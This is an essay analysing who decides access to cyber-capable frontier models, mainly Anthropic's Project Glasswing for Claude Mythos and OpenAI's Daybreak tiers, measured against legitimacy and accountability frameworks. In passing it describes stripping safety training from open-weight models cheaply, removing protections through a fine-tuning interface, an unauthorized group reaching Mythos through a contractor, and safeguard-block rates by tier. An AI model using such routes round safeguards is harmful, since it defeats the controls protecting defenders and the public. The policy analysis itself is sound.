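# Who decides who may use the most powerful AI models: company decisions compared with the Atomic Energy Commission and other public regulators

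## The decision at issue, and what legitimacy and accountability mean

AI companies usually sell access to their models to anyone who pays and accepts the terms. In 2026, some companies began choosing who could use their strongest models, and the US government then overrode some of those choices. The dispute concerns frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

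When a company trains an AI model that is very good at finding serious flaws in software, somebody has to decide which hospitals, banks, governments and researchers may use it and which must wait. A hospital could use the model to find and repair weak points in its records system, but a criminal gang could use it to break into the hospital's computers. (Technology that can be used for both good and harm is called "dual-use".) Anthropic made a selection of this kind for its model Claude Mythos, under the name Project Glasswing. The problem is older than AI. From 1947 to January 1975, a civilian US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, decided who could work with nuclear materials.

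Refusing an organisation access to a model puts it at a disadvantage. A bank that is not on the list of approved users still runs flawed software, while other organisations, and perhaps eventually some attackers, have a tool for finding the flaws. But each additional user adds an account that a thief might steal or an employee might abuse. Any list therefore leaves someone at a disadvantage or at risk, so it matters who draws it up and what anyone can do if they draw it up badly.

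### Release decisions and access decisions

A release decision determines whether a company offers a model to the public at all, while an access decision determines who may use a model, for which purposes and with which safeguards (measures, such as automatic filters, that stop a model from answering dangerous requests). A company that decides against public release may still face hundreds of access decisions, one for every organisation that asks to use the model. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) make a related distinction between how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability. They criticise the usual debate over "open" and "closed" models for blurring the two.

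Whether a company can decide who uses its model depends on where the model runs. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". If the company keeps that file on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, the model is hosted. The company can then check who its customers are, monitor what they do, limit how much they use the model and later cut them off. If the company publishes the file, the model is open-weight. Anyone can then download it, and the company no longer chooses who uses it.

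Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Another team they cite removed the protections from a closed model through the interface that let customers retrain it. But the host of a closed model can notice such an attack and revoke the attacker's access, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The maker of an open-weight model therefore gets only one decision, whether to release it, and can't reverse a release.

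The industry's first well-known attempt to hold a model back concerned its release. In February 2019 OpenAI had a language model, GPT-2, that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would not publish the trained model for fear of "malicious applications", but would release a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million three months later. By then, as OpenAI acknowledged, several other organisations had built systems that could train a model as large as the full GPT-2. Others had also released larger models by the time OpenAI released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, but the company kept to its schedule to give later developers a "test case" of staged release.

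MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, and that some researchers thought successful replications had made the withholding pointless. The lack of detected misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay did any good. The model may have been harmless, or people may have misused it on their own computers, where nobody could see.

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes the GPT-2 release as only "selective disclosure", meaning that OpenAI chose which files to share. The paper argues that this method works badly for dual-use technology, because no amount of know-how lets a user do the good things and none of the bad ones. Its example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so published everything except the last piece of code that produces text. Users either got no text at all or found a substitute for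 the missing code online and could generate the full range of text, including offensive output.

Structured access means letting people use a model in limited ways without giving them the model file. It needs controls on use (who, for what, how much) and controls on modification and copying, since a user who can alter or rebuild the model can get around the use controls. Use controls can be built into the model or they can be procedural. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was an early case of structured access. OpenAI hosted it, approved users, and sorted uses into generally safe ones such as extracting keywords, forbidden ones such as spam, and a middle group to be judged case by case. The selections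 of 2026 are procedural use controls with much higher stakes.

Shevlane acknowledges the objection that this concentrates power in developers, who have products to sell and answer to nobody in particular. The chapter offers two replies. First, governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets what, just as governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. This could make access decisions more legitimate and more uniform. Second, publishing the weights would not distribute this power, because it would let each person use the model as they like but give them no say over how anyone else uses it. The second reply seems right. The first depends on institutions that Shevlane describes as still to be built, and until they exist the developer decides by default.

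Toh and Jain compare three candidates for deciding who may use the most powerful AI models. Developers are fast, but nobody independent verifies what they do. Regulators with statutory thresholds have authority, but they are slow and make coarse distinctions. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, which could certify decisions against published tests. The comparison involves who has the right to decide as well as speed and accuracy.

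### Legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimacy". In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate when it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate when people widely believe it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces the sociological sense to Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief. People may trust a popular company that has no right to rule and despise a properly constituted agency that does. Here, unless otherwise noted, "legitimacy" means the right to make a decision that binds others, and whether people believe in that right is a separate question of fact.

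According to Buchanan and Keohane, a decider's right to make a decision gives people a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the decision's content. A member who has agreed to a club's rules has a reason to follow even the silly ones. Likewise, a hospital that receives a refusal from a legitimate decider has some reason to accept it even while thinking it mistaken, and to press for a better procedure instead of looking for a way round the refusal. If the decider lacks that right, the hospital's only reason to accept the refusal is its merits, which the hospital may judge very differently from the decider.

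One could object that a company needs neither legitimacy nor accountability to decline a customer, since firms decline sales every day and the law generally lets them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, would reply that private firms already govern when they set the terms on which people speak, find information and become visible to others, and that people judge such firms by public standards because the effects are public. Abiri's main examples are social media and search, so the argument applies less directly to a list of approved customers. I think the objection is strong where a competitor offers an equivalent model, but weak where no substitute exists and the refused organisation carries the risk.

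The usual sources of legitimacy are consent or election, fair procedure, and competence that produces good results. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, takes two of them from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. In "government by the people", legitimacy comes from participation, and citizens should obey because the decision grew out of their own expressed preferences. In "government for the people", it comes from results, and citizens should obey because the decision serves their common interest and deals with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", the quality of the procedure between participation and results.

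Companies' strongest argument for deciding who may use their models is their competence. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) states this argument fairly: the providers of the most capable models often know more than downstream users about testing methods, capability thresholds and the signs of catastrophic risk, and they can act before a dangerous capability spreads. This is a good reason to consult a company's engineers but a weaker reason to let the company make the final decision, because the argument compares companies with their customers, and a regulator with access to the same test results might know as much.

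Good results alone would not make a company's decisions legitimate. Scharpf's "government for the people" includes protection against the abuse of power, through individual rights, independent courts and office holders who answer to an electorate, so a record of sensible choices meets only part of his standard. Abiri makes a similar point about procedure, using the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. Reasoned opinions and appeals can justify how a company uses its power over speech, but they do not establish that it should hold that power.

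Elected governments also make decisions that affect people who can't vote for them. Scharpf observes that the people who make a decision are often not the ones who live with it. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for them. A decision in Washington about an American model can likewise determine whether a hospital in Lyon gets to use it, though the hospital's patients elected neither the company's directors nor the US president.

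Buchanan and Keohane offer a standard for bodies in this awkward position. They wrote about institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules without facing a worldwide electorate, and they propose three tests:

- The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights.
- It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain. A feasible alternative that would do much better, without excessive costs of transition, counts against it.
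- Its conduct must match its professed procedures and goals.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these tests it meets and the better it meets them. The standard fits companies imperfectly, since Buchanan and Keohane also presume that a legitimate global institution has the continuing consent of democratic states, and a company's choice of customers has no such consent behind it. But the second test is useful for access decisions because it requires judging whether a company decides better than the regulator or court that could realistically take its place.

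### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relation between a decider and a forum. This is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything admirable in an organisation. The decider must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decider may face consequences. These can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them, but if no consequences are possible, the decider is only supplying information.

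Suppose a medicines agency in a country with a parliament refuses to approve a drug, and the manufacturer challenges the refusal in court. The agency has to give its grounds, and the judges can question whether those grounds satisfy the statute and can set the refusal aside. An audit office might also examine how the agency handles applications in general. Bovens notes that audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings, so they rely on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency. The agency may satisfy the judges and fail the audit, or the reverse, because judges assess legality and auditors assess efficiency.

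Transparency, participation and control resemble accountability but fall short of this definition. If the agency publishes its refusals on a website, it is being transparent, which helps a forum but does not create one. If it consults patients before it decides, it is allowing participation. If the minister simply orders it to approve the drug, the minister is exercising control. Nobody has had to explain anything, and the minister now needs to explain the order to a forum. Government intervention in a company's access decision may be this kind of control.

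A company is almost always accountable to someone. Its board can question and dismiss the chief executive, and its investors can sell their shares. But the hospital that did not get the model has no seat on the board. Buchanan and Keohane describe the same pattern at the World Bank, which for many years was highly accountable to its largest donor countries but not to the people its rules affected.

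### Five questions to ask of an access decision

1. Who decided, and on what authority? The authority might be a statute, a contract or simple ownership of the servers. Bovens warns of the "problem of many hands", in which a decision passes through so many committees and desks that outsiders cannot tell who made it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts from a similar observation about frontier AI, that it has no single centre of control.

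2. By what criteria did they decide, and did they publish them? A forum that doesn't know the standard cannot tell whether the decider met it. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that developers publish a decision register for every release, and points out that they need nobody's permission to do so.

3. Did the decider tell those it refused why? Abiri draws on research into procedural justice, which finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. Security may limit what a decider can disclose, since a full explanation could show an attacker where the safeguards are thin. Abiri's fallback, where individual explanations are not feasible, is to publish stable general principles and give people a way to contest the result.

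4. Who could review or overturn the decision? A second look by the same company may catch a clerical mistake. It is a different thing from review by a court or an agency that can compel a change.

5. How did anyone find and correct errors? The two kinds of error are unequally visible. Admitting a dangerous user may end in an attack that people can trace, whereas refusing a deserving one may leave a flaw unrepaired and nobody aware that the model would have found it. Errors about the model itself are a further problem, because outside testers depend on the developer for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short or shallow testing raises the chance that a dangerous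 capability goes unnoticed, and an access decision that rests on such tests inherits the mistake. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution that persistently keeps outsiders from the information they need to judge it is presumptively illegitimate for that reason alone.

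## Anthropic's selection of users for Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Instead, it gave access to organisations it chose, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similarly powerful tool. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered these users up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay.

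The model's existence was already public because Fortune had reported in March on a draft blog post that Anthropic had put online by accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic wrote in the draft that Mythos was far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security firms fell by between 5% and 11% because investors feared that such models would replace their products.

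### What the model could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public code history and found that the surrounding code was about that old. This check confirms only one of the thousands of flaws, but it was independent of Anthropic.

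To use a flaw, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break into a system. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times.

The UK government's AI Security Institute published its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. Because these exercises test one skill at a time, the Institute had also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance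 to full control. The Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Claude Mythos failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. In May the Institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

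The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network. A small hospital probably looks more like the simulated network than Apple does, yet Apple was on Anthropic's list of users in April. The best defence of the order in which Anthropic gave access is that hospitals run other companies' software, so a fix by Microsoft protects thousands of hospitals at once.

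### What the users found, and how much they fixed

Anthropic reported its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners had found most of these in their own systems. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, accounted for 400 of the flaws. Outsiders couldn't check the total because Anthropic withheld the details until the flaws were fixed. The industry's convention is to wait 90 days before describing a new flaw in public.

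The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, are easier to assess. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the possible flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62%) to be high or critical.

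Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the volunteers and foundations that maintain the projects, and they had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found a lower rate, with 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports. Anthropic explained that the 90 days had barely begun and that maintainers sometimes patch without saying so. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

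In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Schneier thought there was "something fishy" in numbers with so few patches, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The complaint about secrecy is fair, although 90-day disclosure would lead to much the same secrecy at an honest company. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that Mythos does outperform other models, but they measure attacks on simulated networks, not the discovery of flaws in real software.

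By October the totals were much larger. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had a high or critical rating. The partners' figure comes from a survey that yielded 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that organisations sorted their findings differently. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far. That would be about 7% of the vulnerabilities, though the two counts may not cover the same organisations.

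The shortage of repairs affects who should have the model. A company that scans its own code can fix the flaws it finds, while a user who scans other people's code adds to a backlog of repairs that volunteers already can't clear. This is a reason to favour software vendors over most other applicants, and Anthropic roughly did so.

### How Anthropic chose

In April, Anthropic's only published criterion was that the organisations build or maintain critical software infrastructure. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and an attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements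 before it got access.

An applicant could not have worked out its chances from the announcement, because Anthropic did not list the security requirements or explain how it had arrived at the figure of 100 million people. Anthropic also did not name any of the 150 newcomers or any applicants it had turned away, or say who inside the company had made the selection.

The lack of published criteria matters more because Anthropic had business interests in some of the choices. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* mentions new deals for computing capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and all three were launch partners. There is an innocent explanation, since much of the world's software runs on these companies' products, and any sensible list would include at least Amazon and Google. But without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a supplier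 was chosen on merit or as a favour.

At first the terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, participants had asked for confidentiality because they feared that attackers would single them out. In May Anthropic changed the terms to let partners tell regulators, open-source maintainers and the public what they had found, provided they allowed time for repairs. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic on 18 May that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before, so his letter can't have caused the change, although other lawmakers and critics had already been making the same argument.

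Most of what outsiders know about the foreign users comes from the press. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* repeats a Financial Times list of organisations given access in June. The list includes NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the payment-messaging network Swift, the settlement company Euroclear and the South Korean manufacturer Samsung. A few Indian organisations also received access, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) could not identify them.

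US agencies also wanted access, even though the Pentagon was feuding with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow some military uses. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks in mid-April between the White House and Anthropic over terms of access. According to The Decoder, the users by the end of the month included the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and defends government networks.

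Claude Mythos's findings were alarming enough that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. JPMorganChase had access as a launch partner. Quartz reports that community and regional banks had no direct access and depended on larger banks to share findings. Outright refusals are much harder to trace, since neither Anthropic nor a rejected applicant has much reason to announce one.

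In August Anthropic found a way to serve some of these organisations without adding them to the list. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model (by then Mythos 5, a successor) in the background. A customer submits its own code and receives a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot instruct the model directly, for example to write an exploit. This is structured access in Shevlane's sense. It makes exclusion from the list less harmful, because an organisation such as a hospital can get much of the defensive benefit from a security product that it buys anyway.

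### The published rules of October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an existing scheme for vetted security professionals and set out detailed requirements in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It now offers three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
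- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems to test them. Only organisations can apply, with evidence such as testers' professional certificates or a redacted test report.
- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Up to 25 people per organisation may use it, on managed devices and after background checks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

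A user's access level greatly affects what they can do. Anthropic tested another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multi-stage attack problems, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that for a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

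These rules improve on a single phrase because applicants can see what evidence to bring, and unsuccessful ones may reapply after seven days. But Anthropic also judges the second application, and the rules provide no appeal to anyone else. It also reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The organisations it chose in April and June moved into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already used. Newcomers must prove that they need the least restricted level, but the first 200 hold it because Anthropic picked them before publishing any such test.

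### A breach and a White House objection

Some people used Mythos Preview without approval. Bloomberg reported in April that members of a private Discord group had gained access on the day the model was announced. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information from an earlier data leak to guess where the model was. They had used it continuously since then and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. They apparently kept to harmless tasks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company also said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

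The breach did little damage, but it weakens the argument from competence. Anthropic had asked whether its partners could keep the model safe, but the intruders got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A public agency might have done no better, but an outside inspector with the right to examine the arrangements would have had a reason to look at the contractors as well as the customers.

At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) and The Decoder also reported this. Officials, including AI adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute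 is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government. Five weeks later, Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations after what it called close collaboration with the government and others. This was about twice as many as the disputed plan would have added, and it is unclear what had changed in the meantime.

In Bovens's terms, the objection was control rather than accountability, because officials pressed Anthropic to keep the list short but no forum required those officials to explain why a water company should wait for access. The company could not have known whether Anthropic or the White House was keeping it out.

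### Who could make Anthropic change its mind

Anthropic's board of directors has the most power within the company and could have insisted on a different list of users. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect members of the board but don't rule on individual decisions. Anthropic's announcements about Glasswing mention no role for the board or the trust in choosing users, and applicants have no right to be heard by either.

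Anthropic has also committed itself to a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more dangerous. The weakness of such a policy is that the company can rewrite it. Six weeks before the Mythos announcement, a new version took effect without the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's February 2026 article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still held Mythos Preview back, so its restraint evidently did not depend on the pledge, and no one could have used the pledge to compel it.

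The decision to end that restraint was just as hard to check from outside, because Anthropic had published no threshold that a model had to meet before release. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. On 28 May it announced "swift progress" and a release within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it wrote that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. A week later it launched Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class that blocked most cyber work, though it suspended the model within days after an order from the Commerce Department. The engineers may have finished the safeguards in the week before the launch, or Anthropic may have decided that blunt ones were enough.

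A partner can hold Anthropic to its contract, but an organisation that Anthropic refused has no contract to enforce. Investors can vote their shares, and they had a great deal at stake. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) gives a valuation of $965 billion and reports that Anthropic filed to go public in the week of the June expansion. Investors might well press for more customers, but they have no obvious reason to care whether the selection is fair. Journalists can't compel anything, but they did bring the breach to light. The confidentiality terms also changed after lawmakers and critics objected to them.

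In April, public law had little effect on who could use Mythos. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that Anthropic held the model back by choice, that no regulator had the authority to require this, and that no government could have stopped a wide release. The EU's AI Act required companies to reduce systemic risks, but it set no amount, and enforcement was not due to begin until August. The article proposes a legal power to pause a release. That power would have let a government decide whether the public got Mythos, but someone would still have had to choose the 50 organisations.

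### Whether the choice is too political for a company

Anthropic could plausibly have published a principle for choosing users, such as helping democracies defend themselves. Its April announcement called the security of critical infrastructure a priority for democratic countries and said that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Few people in those countries would object to the principle, but it would be very awkward to apply.

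Anthropic would first have to decide which states are democratic enough. Political scientists disagree about how to measure that, and the hardest cases are governments that are changing. If an elected government that already has access starts jailing its opponents, Anthropic must either keep equipping it or cut it off, which would leave the country's hospitals and power stations less well defended. If two factions both claim to be a country's government, giving the model to one of them means taking a side, and refusing both may help whichever is stronger. A powerful autocracy might also press a small democracy to share its access. Foreign ministries already handle such questions badly, and unlike Anthropic, they answer to elected governments.

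A narrower principle, such as giving the model to credible defenders of important software, avoids some of this. But which software counts as important depends on who is judging. Ranking software by the number of people an attack could affect favours large companies and populous markets, so the payment system a small country depends on may rank below an American shopping site. That country's government would rank them differently, and building the model doesn't give Anthropic a better claim to decide. On this argument, a public body should make these choices because every workable criterion contains a political judgement.

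The argument for letting Anthropic choose the users is that no public body existed to do so in April 2026, and that waiting for one would have had worse results. According to Just Security, federal bills on frontier models have repeatedly stalled in committee. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, some of them perhaps without safeguards. On that estimate, spending a year designing an agency would have used up the defenders' entire head start. Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, called giving them extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

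The reply justifies acting in April, because there was then no feasible alternative that would have done much better, which is Buchanan and Keohane's test. But urgency doesn't explain why Anthropic published so little about how it chose. Writing down the security requirements, or telling unsuccessful applicants why they had failed, would have taken days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access and asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those left out. Anthropic answered the question about criteria in October, and could have done so equally well in June.

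The defence also weakens with time, as alternatives become feasible. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might be best placed to do this work in the medium term. Six months later, it had instead brought the US government into the review of applicants for the least restricted level. An American power company that applies now also faces a reviewer indirectly accountable to American voters, while a German one has to satisfy a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

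## OpenAI's tiers of vetted users

Since February 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to OpenAI for access to models that refuse fewer of their requests. Applicants must prove who they are and describe their work, and OpenAI decides whether to approve them. OpenAI first called the scheme Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted in April that OpenAI was trying to spread its defensive tools widely while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations.

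OpenAI vets people because the wording of a request rarely shows whether it is legitimate. A filter that stops a criminal from getting attack code also stops an engineer testing a server.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched the scheme on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals went through an automated identity check, and a limited set of partner organisations could use more permissive models. OpenAI also monitored people who never applied, using automatic filters that looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to an older, less capable model (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*).

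On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI added more tiers and gave users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI might limit the use of permissive models by business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no record of their requests and so can hardly monitor them. These customers might have to give up some privacy to use the model.

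In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published on 7 May 2026, OpenAI planned for most vetted users to work with GPT-5.5 under looser filters and gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to a smaller, more thoroughly checked group. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI still blocked vetted users from stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems without permission.

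OpenAI first released the next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. OpenAI can block a request with a filter outside the model or by training the model to refuse it. Blue gave users GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, without the outside filters. Red gave users GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had also trained to refuse less.

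OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. Blue approval made almost no difference on these requests: GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Some security researchers have complained about this. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that they feel at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's figures support their complaint for offensive testing. But the test contained only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence, such as analysing malicious software.

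### Who qualifies, and what happens to those who don't

OpenAI effectively had four levels of access by the end of November 2026. It lists the models each tier unlocks, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the identity checks for individuals.

| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks | Checks and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer with access to the model | Ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing and patching code | Automatic filters; on Astra, also monitoring of the model's own actions |
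| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but usually not on Astra | For individuals, a government ID, a paid plan and a physical security key; for organisations, a separate review |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber | Administrators switch it on for chosen staff or projects; internal use only |
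| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | OpenAI's strongest cyber model | Connections from approved internet addresses only; extra safety processing for customers with zero data retention |

OpenAI judges applicants by their identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It states that no contract or purchase guarantees approval. This is more than Anthropic published in April, and it lets applicants prepare. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs the four factors, and the last could easily favour a well-known security firm over the only engineer at a small hospital. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Daybreak's partner list also needed government approval, which is not among the published factors.

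The rules have also become stricter. In August OpenAI announced that both tiers were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, though a few held it as an exception. OpenAI takes open applications for its less dangerous models, but for GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest, it again picks a limited number of customers, much as Anthropic did for Mythos.

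OpenAI tells refused applicants very little about why they were refused. They can try again if the verification system offers another attempt, but support staff cannot overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it, and OpenAI's guidance describes no appeal. Some secrecy makes sense, but OpenAI could tell applicants whether the problem was the document, the country or the proposed work without revealing much about its checks.

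OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Blue and removed access from the affected individuals. It apologised and admitted that the error was its own, but those users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. A public agency that withdrew a licence this way would normally have to justify the decision in court if the holder challenged it.

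The checks also cannot establish what a user intends to do, since a genuine passport proves only identity. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the measures will not prevent all misuse. The checks make it easier to trace a user who causes harm and to cut off the account.

### Access programmes for academics

Companies also give academics free or discounted access to their models. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of access programmes for researchers as of 19 September 2026. She kept the ten of 15 programmes that offered researchers frontier models or AI computing, had public terms and still took applications. Six belonged to AI companies (two to OpenAI and four to Anthropic), one to a public agency, and three to universities or a consortium. The sample did not include Daybreak.

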